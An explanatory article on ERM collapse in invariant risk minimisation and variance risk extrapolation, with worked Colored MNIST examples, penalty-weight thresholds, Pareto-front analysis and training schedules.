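# ERM collapse in invariance-based out-of-distribution generalisation: what it is and how to detect it in training curves

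## What do IRM and VREx add to ordinary training?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a model's ability to predict well on data from a distribution it did not train on. A model trained on chest scans from three hospitals needs this ability at a fourth, where the scanner and the patients differ. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does not account for such a change. Since 2019 researchers have proposed methods that do, and two of the best known are invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (VREx, or V-REx in the original paper). Both train on data from several sources and add a penalty meant to discourage the model from relying on correlations that change between sources. In practice the penalty often has little effect and the model ends up behaving like one trained with ERM, an outcome called ERM collapse.

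### Cows on grass

ERM picks the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples, wherever they come from. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. Suppose most training photographs of cows show them on grass. A green background then predicts the label "cow" quite well, so a model that uses both the background and the animal's shape gets a lower average loss than one that uses the shape alone, and ERM has no penalty for using the background.

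The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports the output of a commercial image tagger on three photographs. The tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal". Because three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of animal images from the camera locations it had trained on and 41% from new locations, although the overall mix of species was similar.

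*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced IRM, uses the cow example in a thought experiment with two countries. In the first country, 80% of the cow pictures have a green background, and in the second, 90% do. Each country is an *environment*, a labelled group of data drawn from one distribution. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, which suggests that it might break elsewhere. A cow's shape should relate to the label in the same way in both countries, so shape is an *invariant feature*. Grass is a *spurious feature*, one whose relation to the label changes between environments.

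Training can use the differences between environments only if the data from each environment is kept separate. Standard practice is to pool the data and shuffle it, which, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, discards the information about what changed from source to source. The makers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, deliberately mixed digits from different writers in this way.

A small regression problem from the same paper shows how faint the clue can be. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing on both variables fits better, but the weight on X₂ is 10/11 (about 0.91) in the first environment and 20/21 (about 0.95) in the second. ERM on the merged data puts most of its weight on X₂, so an intervention that sets X₂ to a huge constant ruins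 the predictions. Minimising the loss of the worst training environment, a common approach to robustness, does not help here. Arjovsky and colleagues show that it amounts to minimising a weighted average of the same losses, and minimising any such average still puts most of the weight on X₂.

Invariance methods aim to learn the *optimal invariant predictor*, which *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) defines as the predictor that recovers all the invariant features, makes the best possible use of them, and ignores everything else.

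### IRM: one classifier for every environment

IRM splits the model into two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write R_e for the average loss in environment e, which the literature calls its risk. The IRM problem is then:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

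The first line is ERM. The second adds constraints that each contain a minimisation, which makes the problem two-level. Suppose Φ retains the grass. The best classifier on top of it gives grass more weight in the 90% country than in the 80% country, so no single w is best in both, and the constraint rules out this Φ. If Φ retains only the shape, one classifier can be best in every country. For the usual losses, the constraint is equivalent to requiring that, among inputs that Φ maps to the same value, the expected label is the same in every environment.

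Solving a minimisation inside every constraint is too hard for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore trained with a simpler objective, IRMv1:

Σ_e [ R_e(w·Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], evaluated at w = 1.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" reaches its practical objective in two steps. The first replaces the hard constraint with a penalty for breaking it. This penalty uses the gradient of the loss with respect to w, which is zero when w is already the best classifier for environment e and, for a convex loss, only then. The more obvious penalty, the distance between w and that best classifier, is discontinuous at the solution the method is meant to find.

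In the second step, IRMv1 fixes w at the number 1. If training could change both w and Φ, it could shrink Φ and enlarge w by the same factor, which would drive the penalty towards zero without changing the predictions. With w fixed, Φ is the whole model and its output is the prediction, while w remains only as a dummy multiplier on that output. The coefficient λ is the *penalty weight*, which sets how much invariance counts relative to predictive accuracy.

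The gradient measures whether scaling all the model's outputs up or down slightly would reduce the loss in environment e. For example, a model might rely on grass, with its confidence tuned to the pooled data, where 85% of the cows stand on green. This model is overconfident in the 80% country, where smaller outputs would reduce the loss, and underconfident in the 90% country, where larger outputs would. The two gradients have opposite signs and cancel in the pooled average, which is why ERM can settle on this model. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, so they cannot cancel. A model that relies on shape can have the right confidence in both countries, in which case its penalty is zero.

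Rosenfeld and colleagues state that if the inner minimisation is convex, a model with zero penalty satisfies the invariance constraint, and an infinite λ makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one. However, this constraint applies only to the chosen class of classifiers. For IRMv1, which uses a single multiplier as the classifier, it is weaker than the constraint in the full IRM problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) presents simple cases where this difference matters.

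Two details affect how to interpret a logged penalty. With small random batches, squaring a noisy gradient would overestimate the penalty, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the gradients from two separate batches. The product is correct on average, but individual values can be negative. The penalty weight λ can also be very large. Their sample code multiplies the loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to setting λ to 100,000.

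### VREx: equal losses

VREx drops the classifier and the gradient and looks only at the losses. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, minimise

Σ_e R_e + β·Var(R_1, …, R_E),

where E is the number of training environments, Var is the variance of their losses, and β is the penalty weight. A model that relies on grass does better where grass is the more reliable sign, so its losses differ and the variance is positive. A model that relies on shape should do about equally well everywhere. Krueger and colleagues add a geometric argument. If the loss does not change between an environment with 80% and one with 90%, it should not change much either when the same shift continues further, to 50% or to 10%.

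The argument holds only if the environments are equally difficult. If one hospital's scans are blurrier than another's, even the optimal invariant predictor has unequal losses, and VREx can then force the model to do badly on the clear scans to match its loss on the blurry ones. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and found that IRM did better where noise varied between environments, while VREx did better where the mix of inputs also varied.

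In both methods, two further problems can occur even when the penalty is zero. First, a model that ignores its input and always outputs zero has a zero gradient, so its IRM penalty is zero. Its VREx penalty is also zero if the environments are equally difficult, because its losses are then equal. Only the loss term discourages this model. Second, neither penalty can detect a spurious feature whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment. If both countries photographed 85% of their cows on grass, grass would pass as invariant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attributes this limitation to the choice of environments.

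### The penalty weight as a dial

When λ or β is zero, the penalty disappears from the objective, leaving Σ_e R_e. If the environments are equally large, this sum is the average loss over all examples multiplied by a constant, so its minimiser is the ERM solution. If they differ in size, each R_e must be weighted by the number of examples in its environment for this to hold. ERM is therefore a special case of both methods, and the penalty weight controls how far their objectives depart from it.

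Raising the penalty weight λ above zero does not remove spurious features all at once. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) derives how strongly a small model relies on a spurious feature, which the paper calls a shortcut, as λ grows. ERM has no term that acts against the shortcut. VREx reduces reliance on it gradually, but some remains at any finite λ. Under IRM, reliance can rise again as λ increases, or drop sharply at large values. Ordinary neural networks trained on the same synthetic data showed the same broad patterns, but the changes happened at different values of λ.

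### Colored MNIST

Most of the research on these methods uses a test problem that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST. Colored MNIST has one invariant feature, the shape of the digit, and one spurious feature, its colour. Its recipe has three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
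3. Colour the digit red or green to match the final label, but use the wrong colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments, 0.9 in the test environment.

The label noise in the second step makes the problem hard. Even perfect recognition of the digit gives the right label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label more accurately than that in both training environments, but its correlation with the label reverses at test time.

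| Ideal predictor | Training, colour 80% reliable | Training, colour 90% reliable | Test, colour 10% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Predicting from colour alone therefore gives an average training accuracy of 85%. Real networks trained with ERM get results close to those in the colour-only row, with 17% test accuracy in the original experiments.

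Kamath and colleagues reduced the problem to a version with two bits, one for shape and one for colour, in which the losses can be calculated exactly. The labels are −1 and +1, and the loss is half the squared error. The ERM solution uses both bits, but colour determines every predicted label and shape only adjusts the confidence. They give its test loss as 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the predictor that IRM selects, which uses only shape. The remaining entries below follow from the same definitions.

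| Predictor | Training loss, colour 80% | Training loss, colour 90% | IRMv1 penalty (sum, before λ) | Variance of losses (before β) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM solution | 0.269 | 0.167 | 0.0036 | 0.0026 | 0.985 |
| Shape only | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Always outputs 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

On the test environment, the ERM solution does worse than a predictor that outputs zero for every image. Its loss there is a *held-out OOD loss*, meaning the loss on an environment that differs from the training environments and is not used in training. In the training columns, the ERM solution has the lowest loss of the three predictors, with an average of 0.218 against 0.375 for shape alone.

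A method that works on this problem must therefore end with a higher training loss than ERM. The ERM solution has the lowest possible average training loss by definition, and colour carries information about the training labels that shape does not. Ignoring colour raises the average loss by about 0.16, which corresponds to a drop of ten percentage points in ideal training accuracy. Krueger and colleagues describe the same conflict for VREx, where the quickest way to make the losses more equal is often to raise the lowest one. When they increased β on Colored MNIST, the training losses rose and performance became more even across test environments with different colour correlations.

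How much worse the optimal invariant predictor fits the training data depends on the label noise. If shape determined the label perfectly, this predictor would make no errors in any environment, and its training loss would be no higher than any other model's. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it does clearly worse on the training data than the model that fails to generalise.

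## What counts as ERM collapse, and what is a different failure?

An invariance method has collapsed to ERM when its final model behaves like the model ERM would have produced from the same data. The natural comparison is a *matched ERM run*, which uses the same data, model, optimiser and random seed but a penalty weight of zero. After a collapse, the two runs have about the same losses and predictions on both the training environments and shifted data. Both models also differ from the optimal invariant predictor, which on Colored MNIST would use only the digit's shape.

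"ERM collapse" is an informal term. Rosenfeld and colleagues (ICLR 2021) used it in an appendix to describe a simulation in which they found IRM "frequently collapsing to the ERM solution" unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully. They set no numerical threshold. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) write of IRM "degenerating to ERM", but use "collapse" for the drop in an ERM model's performance when a shortcut stops working.

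### Comparing a run with its matched ERM run

Experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues show what the comparison looks like when IRM has not collapsed. The team classified texts by training only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, so the ERM and IRM runs had the same trainable parameters. Both also used the same learning rate, number of steps and seeds. The spurious feature was an inserted word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the shifted test data.

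On Amazon book reviews similar to the training data, IRM was 75.8% accurate and ERM was 81.4%. On shifted reviews, IRM's accuracy was 67.2% and ERM's was 11.7%. The pattern was the same for news articles and film plots. A collapsed IRM run would have matched ERM's accuracy on both kinds of data.

Average scores can hide a difference between two models, which is why the definition also includes predictions. In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. They tested each model on reviews with no added name, with a name that fitted the label, and with a misleading name. Over all three kinds of review, accuracy was 73.9% for ERM and 70.4% for IRM with λ at 100. With a misleading name, however, it was 57.4% for ERM and 67.1% for IRM, and with a fitting name it was 87.0% for ERM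 and 72.6% for IRM. The penalty had made the model less dependent on the names, although Grunenwald and colleagues caution that opposite effects on positive and negative reviews may hide some remaining dependence.

The shifted data must also differ enough from the training data for the loss to distinguish the ERM solution from an invariant predictor. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the ERM solution's loss rises linearly as colour becomes less reliable. When colour matches the label about 70% of the time, the ERM solution and the shape-only predictor have the same loss, even though they are very different predictors. At the usual test setting, their losses differ greatly.

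A model can have a very small IRM penalty without good OOD accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) reports that this happens when IRM overfits. In the same experiments, ERM and Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, had similar OOD accuracy, but Mixup had a much higher IRM penalty.

ERM runs with different seeds differ slightly, so a run can reasonably be counted as "about the same" as ERM if it falls within the spread of several ERM runs. A run can also end partway between ERM and the invariant predictor, so collapse is a matter of degree.

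### Runs that never leave ERM and runs that return to it

Some runs never move away from the ERM solution, which may happen because the penalty weight λ is too small or the penalty takes effect too late. Training commonly starts with little or no penalty for some epochs (passes through the data) and then raises it, so the model is already close to ERM when the penalty takes effect. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) found that IRMv1's performance on Colored MNIST depends heavily on λ and the number of these pretraining epochs. IRMv1 may fail to enforce its constraint if either is poorly chosen.

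Other runs move away from the ERM solution and later return to it. Partway through training, such a model relied less on the spurious feature than it does at the end, so an earlier checkpoint may generalise better. A run that never left the ERM solution has no such checkpoint. Both kinds of run can end with the same losses, and only measurements taken during training can distinguish them.

### A penalty that removes every feature

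When a run stays at ERM, raising the penalty weight too far can produce a model that ignores its input. Kamath and colleagues show that, because of sampling noise, the predictor that always outputs zero can be the only one with no IRM penalty.

Kamath and colleagues give an example with three environments in which shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time. If these rates are exact, IRM finds the shape-only predictor. To reflect the small errors in a finite dataset, they changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes to the colour rates. For squared loss, the best output for a shape-only predictor has the sign of the predicted label and a magnitude of one minus twice the disagreement rate, which is 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three environments. No single magnitude is best in all three, so the shape-only predictor slightly violates the constraint. The zero predictor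 satisfies it exactly, and the constrained problem selects it. IRMv1 allows small violations when λ is moderate, but Kamath and colleagues expect it to lose the good predictor as λ grows on a fixed dataset.

Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on 256 examples per environment began to lose the invariant features at a lower penalty weight than models trained on 8,192. They attribute this to larger random fluctuations in the small samples, which can make a stable feature look unstable.

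VREx can damage a good predictor by a different route. With two environments, the variance of the losses is a quarter of their squared difference, so the VREx objective is:

R₁ + R₂ + (β/4)(R₁ − R₂)².

If R₁ is below R₂ by more than 2/β, increasing R₁ alone reduces the objective. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) analyses this weakness when one environment has reliable labels and the other may not. The objective can then improve while the model gets worse on the reliable data. At the ERM solution of the two-bit problem, the losses differ by 0.102, so the effect begins at a β of about 20. Removing the model's reliance on colour there requires some increase in the lower loss, but the model may also lose its reliance on shape.

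A constant predictor is easy to distinguish from ERM collapse by its training loss. In a two-class problem with the logistic loss, for example, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of about 0.693 in every environment, well above ERM's loss on the training data. Judged by OOD loss alone, the method could appear to have worked, because a constant predictor does better than ERM in the reversed environment of the two-bit problem.

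### IRMv1 can select the wrong predictor

IRMv1 can also learn a different predictor from ERM that does worse on shifted data, because its constraint is weaker than that of the full IRM problem. Kamath and colleagues give a two-bit example in which the weaker constraint allows such a predictor.

Each environment is written as a pair of error rates, the first for shape and the second for colour. The training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), and the test environment is (0.1, 0.9). Unlike in standard Colored MNIST, shape now predicts the label better than colour does in training. The table lists each predictor's output when shape indicates the label +1. The outputs have the opposite sign when shape indicates −1.

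| Predictor | Output if colour agrees with shape | Output if colour disagrees | Training loss, (0.1, 0.2) | Training loss, (0.1, 0.25) | Test loss, (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, as λ grows without limit | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the outputs they list for it give a loss of 0.30. The three methods rank in the same order with either value.

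Full IRM selects a predictor that ignores colour, so its two outputs are equal. ERM is less confident when colour disagrees with shape, and IRMv1 is less confident still. As λ rises from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly away from ERM and relies more on colour. All three predictors still choose the label that shape indicates, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. The failure is misplaced confidence, which affects the loss but would not appear in a plot of accuracy.

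The algebra explains why IRMv1 accepts this predictor. Let a be the output when colour agrees with shape, b the output when it disagrees, and q the error rate of colour. For squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty in an environment is zero when:

a²(0.9 − 0.8q) + b²(0.1 + 0.8q) = a(0.9 − q) + b(q − 0.1).

Both sides are straight-line functions of q. If they are equal at two values of q, they are equal at every value. Two training environments therefore leave the same solutions as a thousand would, provided that shape has the same error rate in all of them. There are four solutions of this form:

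- a = b = 0, the zero predictor;
- a = b = 0.8, the shape-only predictor;
- a = 0.96 and b = 0.29, the predictor that IRMv1 selects here;
- a = 0.29 and b = 0.96, its mirror image.

The solution is whichever of these has the lowest training loss. When the average q is below about 0.29, that is the predictor with outputs 0.96 and 0.29. Adding environments in which colour is also a fairly good guide to the label keeps the average in this range, so the solution stays the same. Kamath and colleagues calculate that IRMv1 would select the shape-only predictor if the average were between 0.29 and 0.71. Reaching that range requires environments in which colour is a much poorer guide.

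Results from neural networks only partly matched these calculations. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings. On the standard Colored MNIST problem, IRMv1 had clearly lower test loss than ERM. On an image version of the example above, the two methods had about the same test loss, although the exact solutions predict that IRMv1 should be worse. Its disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately. In an ordinary network, this failure can therefore produce an OOD loss that looks like ERM collapse. Comparing the two models' outputs on images whose colour and shape conflict would help distinguish this failure from ERM collapse.

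### When ERM already gives the right answer

Matching ERM is a failure only if ERM itself fails. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares ERM and IRM under different kinds of shift. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes between environments but the probability of each label for a given input does not. For example, one country's photographs might show more calves than another's, but the same photograph would have the same label in both. The best prediction for each input is then the same in every environment, and ERM and IRM both converge to it if the model is flexible enough to represent it.

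The two methods also need similar amounts of data. Suppose there are H candidate models, the loss is at most L, and the result should be within ν of the lowest possible loss with probability 1 − δ. Ahuja and colleagues prove that (8L²/ν²)·log(2H/δ) examples are enough for ERM and that, for a large class of models, (8L²/ν²)·log(4H/δ) are enough for IRM. The difference is (8L²/ν²)·log 2, which does not grow with the number of models.

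But if the spurious feature is an effect of the label, or if a hidden factor influences both, ERM continues to use the feature even with unlimited data. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for certain linear and polynomial models, IRM comes close to the invariant predictor with enough data and enough suitably varied environments.

They tested these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. For the covariate-shift version, they coloured the digits at random and then discarded most of the images whose colour did not match the label. Colour then matched the label as often as in the original problem, but the labels had no noise, so shape determined them completely and colour added no information. ERM and IRM had similar test errors on this version. IRM did better on the other three. Where a hidden factor linked colour and label, IRM's error was 45%, only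 slightly better than guessing, and ERM's was 70%.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues also do not expect IRM to improve on ERM under pure covariate shift. VREx might, because equalising the losses can force a small model to use more of its capacity on rare kinds of input.

These results concern ideal solutions, and a real network may fall short of them. If an IRM network and its matched ERM network both still use colour, they match each other but not the optimal invariant predictor, so the run counts as a collapse. A run also counts as a collapse when the training environments are identical, because Grunenwald and colleagues describe IRM as reducing to ERM in that case. If the spurious correlation then reverses at test time, the ERM solution is wrong even though the optimisation did not fail.

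### When the network never learns the invariant feature

An invariance penalty can discourage a model from using a spurious feature, but it can't give the model an invariant feature to use instead. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 case study by Dranker, He and Belinkov on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On realistic data, models had difficulty learning complex features in place of the spurious ones, and IRM performed little better than ERM. The choice of environments may also have limited the improvement. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the same study found limited benefits when the environments were natural genres of text, and better results when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

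Wang and colleagues show that, in a small model, a feature's weight stays at zero unless the strength of its correlation with the label, |E[XY]|, exceeds μ, the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights). IRM and VREx barely change this threshold, since they mainly shrink the weights of features the model has already learned. Neither method can therefore make this model learn an invariant feature that is too weak for ERM to learn.

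A weak invariant feature can limit IRM even when the penalty has a large effect. Grunenwald and colleagues trained models to tell pairs of professions apart from short biographies, with gender as the spurious feature. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy on the reversed data from ERM's 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance. For disc jockeys and nurses, it reached 91.7%. The descriptions of attorneys and paralegals are much more alike, so the frozen language model may have provided too little information to separate them. Some remaining reliance on gender could also explain the low accuracy.

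If the network has not learned the invariant feature, its losses can meet every part of the definition of ERM collapse. Training the same network on data without the spurious feature, such as greyscale digits, can help check for this. If it performs at chance, changing the penalty weight will not help. If it performs well, it can learn the invariant feature, but it may not have done so when colour was an easier guide.

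### Expected losses for each outcome

The table applies when the spurious correlation reverses in the shifted environment and the environments are otherwise equally difficult. "Chance level" is the loss of a model that does not use its input.

| Outcome | Training loss | OOD loss |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal invariant predictor | Above ERM if the spurious feature adds information about the training labels | About the same as its training loss, and below ERM |
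| ERM collapse | Same as the matched ERM run | Same as the matched ERM run, and above the invariant predictor |
| Constant predictor | Chance level, above ERM | Chance level, which can be below ERM |
| Wrong predictor under IRMv1 | Slightly above ERM in the two-bit example | Above ERM in the two-bit example, but about the same in ordinary networks |
| ERM and the invariant predictor coincide | Same as both | Same as both |
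| Invariant feature never learned | Same as ERM, or near chance level if the penalty removes the spurious feature | Same as ERM, or near chance level if the penalty removes the spurious feature |

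## How does the average training loss win against the invariance penalty?

On Colored MNIST, a model that uses colour has a lower average training loss, while a model that ignores colour has a lower invariance penalty. If the penalty weight is too small, the model with the lowest total loss still uses colour, so even a perfect optimiser would return a collapsed model. With a larger weight, the model with the lowest total loss can be one that uses shape instead, but training may still fail to find it.

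### How large the weight has to be

Take two candidate predictors, one that uses only colour and one that uses only shape, and treat their error rates as losses. Colour has error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments. Shape has an error rate of 0.25 in both. The VREx objective, the sum of the losses plus β times their variance, is then:

- colour only: 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.0025β = 0.30 + 0.0025β
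- shape only: 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.50

Shape has the lower total only if 0.0025β exceeds 0.20, so β must be greater than 80. If colour's error rates were 0.14 and 0.16 instead, their sum would still be 0.30, but the variance would fall to 0.0001 and the threshold for β would rise to 2,000. Halving the difference between the two error rates quadruples the threshold.

| Colour's error rates | Variance | β above which shape beats colour |
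|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.0025 | 80 |
| 0.14 and 0.16 | 0.0001 | 2,000 |
| 0.145 and 0.155 | 0.000025 | 8,000 |

The threshold also depends on how much worse shape fits the training data. If shape were wrong only 15% of the time, both predictors would have a sum of 0.30 and any positive β would favour shape. The threshold changes with the choice of loss too. With the squared losses of the two-bit problem, the shape-only predictor beats the ERM solution once β exceeds about 120. Some papers average the losses instead of adding them, which halves the threshold when there are two environments.

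A network can also settle between the two candidates. Suppose it uses colour on a randomly chosen fraction p of the images and shape on the rest. With colour errors of 0.1 and 0.2, the VREx objective becomes:

0.50 − 0.20p + 0.0025βp².

For β up to 40, the minimum is at p = 1, so the best model uses colour alone. Above 40, the minimum is at p = 40/β. At the threshold of 80, the best model of this kind still uses colour on half the images, and at 2,000 it uses colour on 2% of them. The fraction never reaches zero at a finite weight, because the loss falls in proportion to p while the penalty grows with p², so a small enough reliance on colour lowers the loss by more than it adds in penalty. Wang, He and Cui found the same gradual decline under VREx in their small model.

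With real networks, a successful run can have much lower training accuracy than ERM. In the Colored MNIST experiments of Krueger and colleagues, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, while VREx reached 71.5% and 68.7%. VREx had its lowest loss on the worse training environment at a β of 100, but higher values generalised more evenly, so choosing β by that loss would give too low a value.

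No single penalty weight suits every task. Krueger and colleagues searched values from 100 to 1,000,000 on variants of Colored MNIST. They used 1 for simulated robot control and 0.1 for PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

### Gradients that conflict

Gradient descent follows the slope of the objective from wherever the model is. For VREx with E environments, the slope is a weighted sum of the slopes of the separate losses:

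Σ_e [1 + (2β/E)(R_e − R̄)] ∇R_e, where R̄ is the mean of the losses.

ERM gives every environment a weight of 1. VREx gives a weight above 1 to environments with above-average losses and below 1 to those with below-average losses. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.2 and β is 80, the weights are −3 and 5. The negative weight is the incentive described earlier to raise the lower loss, which ERM would reduce. If the losses are 0.14 and 0.16, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, so VREx pushes both losses down, as ERM does.

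The formula also explains why the VREx gradient fades. As the losses approach each other, every weight approaches 1 and the step approaches an ERM step. A model that relies on colour can have nearly equal losses from the start if colour is about equally reliable in both environments.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (the PAIR paper) measures the conflict by the cosine similarity between gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It compares the gradient of the average loss with those of seven invariance penalties, including IRMv1 and VREx, and averages the similarity over the 50 epochs after pretraining. Similarity tended to be low for all seven penalties. Low similarity is weaker evidence of conflict than negative similarity, since a step along one of two perpendicular gradients leaves the other objective roughly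 unchanged.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* also tests the fading directly. It fixes colour's error rate at 0.1 in one Colored MNIST environment and moves the rate in the other closer to 0.1. VREx's test accuracy fell more sharply than IRMv1's. The paper's explanation is that VREx's variance signal vanishes while the IRMv1 signal remains, and that noise in small batches weakens the variance signal further.

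However, if a colour-only predictor uses squared loss and its confidence is optimal for the pooled data, both penalties shrink with the square of the difference between the environments. The IRMv1 penalty stays large only if the model is over- or underconfident on the pooled data. In that case, part of the penalty's gradient corrects the confidence, and that part carries no information about which feature is invariant.

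### Models that no penalty weight selects

Tuning the penalty weight assumes that some value leads to the desired model. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* identifies two ways this assumption can fail. Its analysis treats the loss and the penalty as separate objectives and examines the *Pareto optimal* models, those for which no other model is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. These models form a trade-off curve called the Pareto front.

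The desired model may not be on the curve. In the two-bit examples where IRMv1 selects a predictor that uses colour, both that predictor and the shape-only one have zero penalty, but the one that uses colour has a lower loss, so it has a lower total objective at every penalty weight.

Adding the VREx penalty removes this rival. Suppose again that a and b are the outputs when colour agrees and disagrees with shape. With squared loss, a zero IRMv1 penalty makes the average squared output equal to the average product of output and label in each environment. If the loss is also equal across environments, as a zero VREx penalty requires, both averages must be the same in every environment. Since colour's error rate differs between environments, this is possible only if a = b, which leaves the shape-only predictor and the predictor that always outputs zero. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*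 proves the result for squared and logistic loss and calls the loss combined with both penalties IRMX.

A model can also be on the curve but unreachable with a weighted sum. Sampling noise can cause this. Suppose a network can learn only the three predictors below. The shape-only error rates differ slightly from 0.25, as they might with about 2,000 images per environment.

| Predictor | Error rates | Sum | Variance |
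|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.14 and 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.000100 |
| Shape only | 0.241 and 0.259 | 0.50 | 0.000081 |
| Constant | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

All three predictors are Pareto optimal, because each step down the table raises the sum and lowers the variance. The shape-only predictor beats the colour predictor only if β is above about 10,500, and beats the constant predictor only if β is below about 6,200, so no β makes it the best of the three. As β rises past 7,000, the best model switches directly from the colour predictor to the constant one. On a graph of loss against penalty, the shape-only predictor lies above the straight line between the other two, on a non-convex part of the curve, where minimising a weighted sum can never reach it.

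With exact error rates, the shape-only predictor has no variance, and a large enough β selects it. The problem arises when noise gives that predictor a small penalty. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that adding a third objective makes non-convex regions more likely, but its experiments do not show directly that the shape-only network lies in one.

### When to raise the penalty

Researchers usually raise the penalty weight sharply after pretraining, which Krueger and colleagues call a "waterfall" schedule. They found that the timing of this rise was critical. On Colored MNIST, they got the best results by raising the weight after about 100 epochs. They lowered the learning rate by the same proportion at that point, which keeps the larger objective from producing much larger steps. An exponential schedule did significantly worse, although its accuracy stayed above 50%.

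In their explanation of successful training, the network first learns features that predict the label, and the penalty then selects the stable ones. During ERM training on Colored MNIST, accuracy reached about 85% on the training environments and 15% on the test environment within a few epochs. Accuracy on greyscale digits kept improving after that, so the network was still learning about shape even though its predictions on coloured images followed colour.

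If the penalty weight rises too early, the network has not yet learned useful features to choose between. The quickest way to reduce the penalty is to output a constant, which stops learning. If the weight rises too late, the network has begun to memorise individual training images and the losses approach zero in every environment, so the penalty has little effect.

Krueger and colleagues suggest a way to decide when to raise the penalty weight without using test data. They set aside validation images on which colour matches the label 85% of the time, the same average as in training. Neither colour nor shape can predict more than 85% of these labels, so a training accuracy that climbs above the validation accuracy indicates memorisation. Test accuracy was highest when they raised the weight just as this gap began to grow. They developed the rule from the same Colored MNIST runs that support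 it, and they say it needs testing on another task.

The schedule interacts with the other settings. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings on each of several harder versions of Colored MNIST, in which the mix of classes, digits or colour shades also differed between environments. Their search, similar to the one in the original IRM experiments, varied the network's width, the learning rate, weight decay, the penalty weight, the length of training and the step at which the penalty rose, between 50 and 250. With large differences between the environments, VREx beat chance in 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for colour shades, while IRM did so in none.

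The optimiser's record of past gradients can also affect the result. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each step by running averages of past gradients, and these averages are out of date after a sudden rise in the penalty. In the experiments of *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, clearing them at the end of pretraining improved IRMv1 on Colored MNIST but was not necessary for VREx.

### Weights that change at every step

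PAIR replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that the optimiser recalculates. After ordinary ERM training, it optimises the three objectives of IRMX: the average loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the losses. The user assigns each objective a preference, by default 1, 10¹⁰ and 10¹². The optimiser searches for a point on the trade-off curve where each objective times its preference gives the same number. At an average loss of 0.5, this would require an IRMv1 penalty of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and a variance of 5 × 10⁻¹³.

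Each step has three parts:

1. Calculate the gradient of each objective separately.
2. Find non-negative weights, adding up to one, that move the model towards the required balance without raising the objective that is furthest from it.
3. Update the model with the weighted sum of the gradients.

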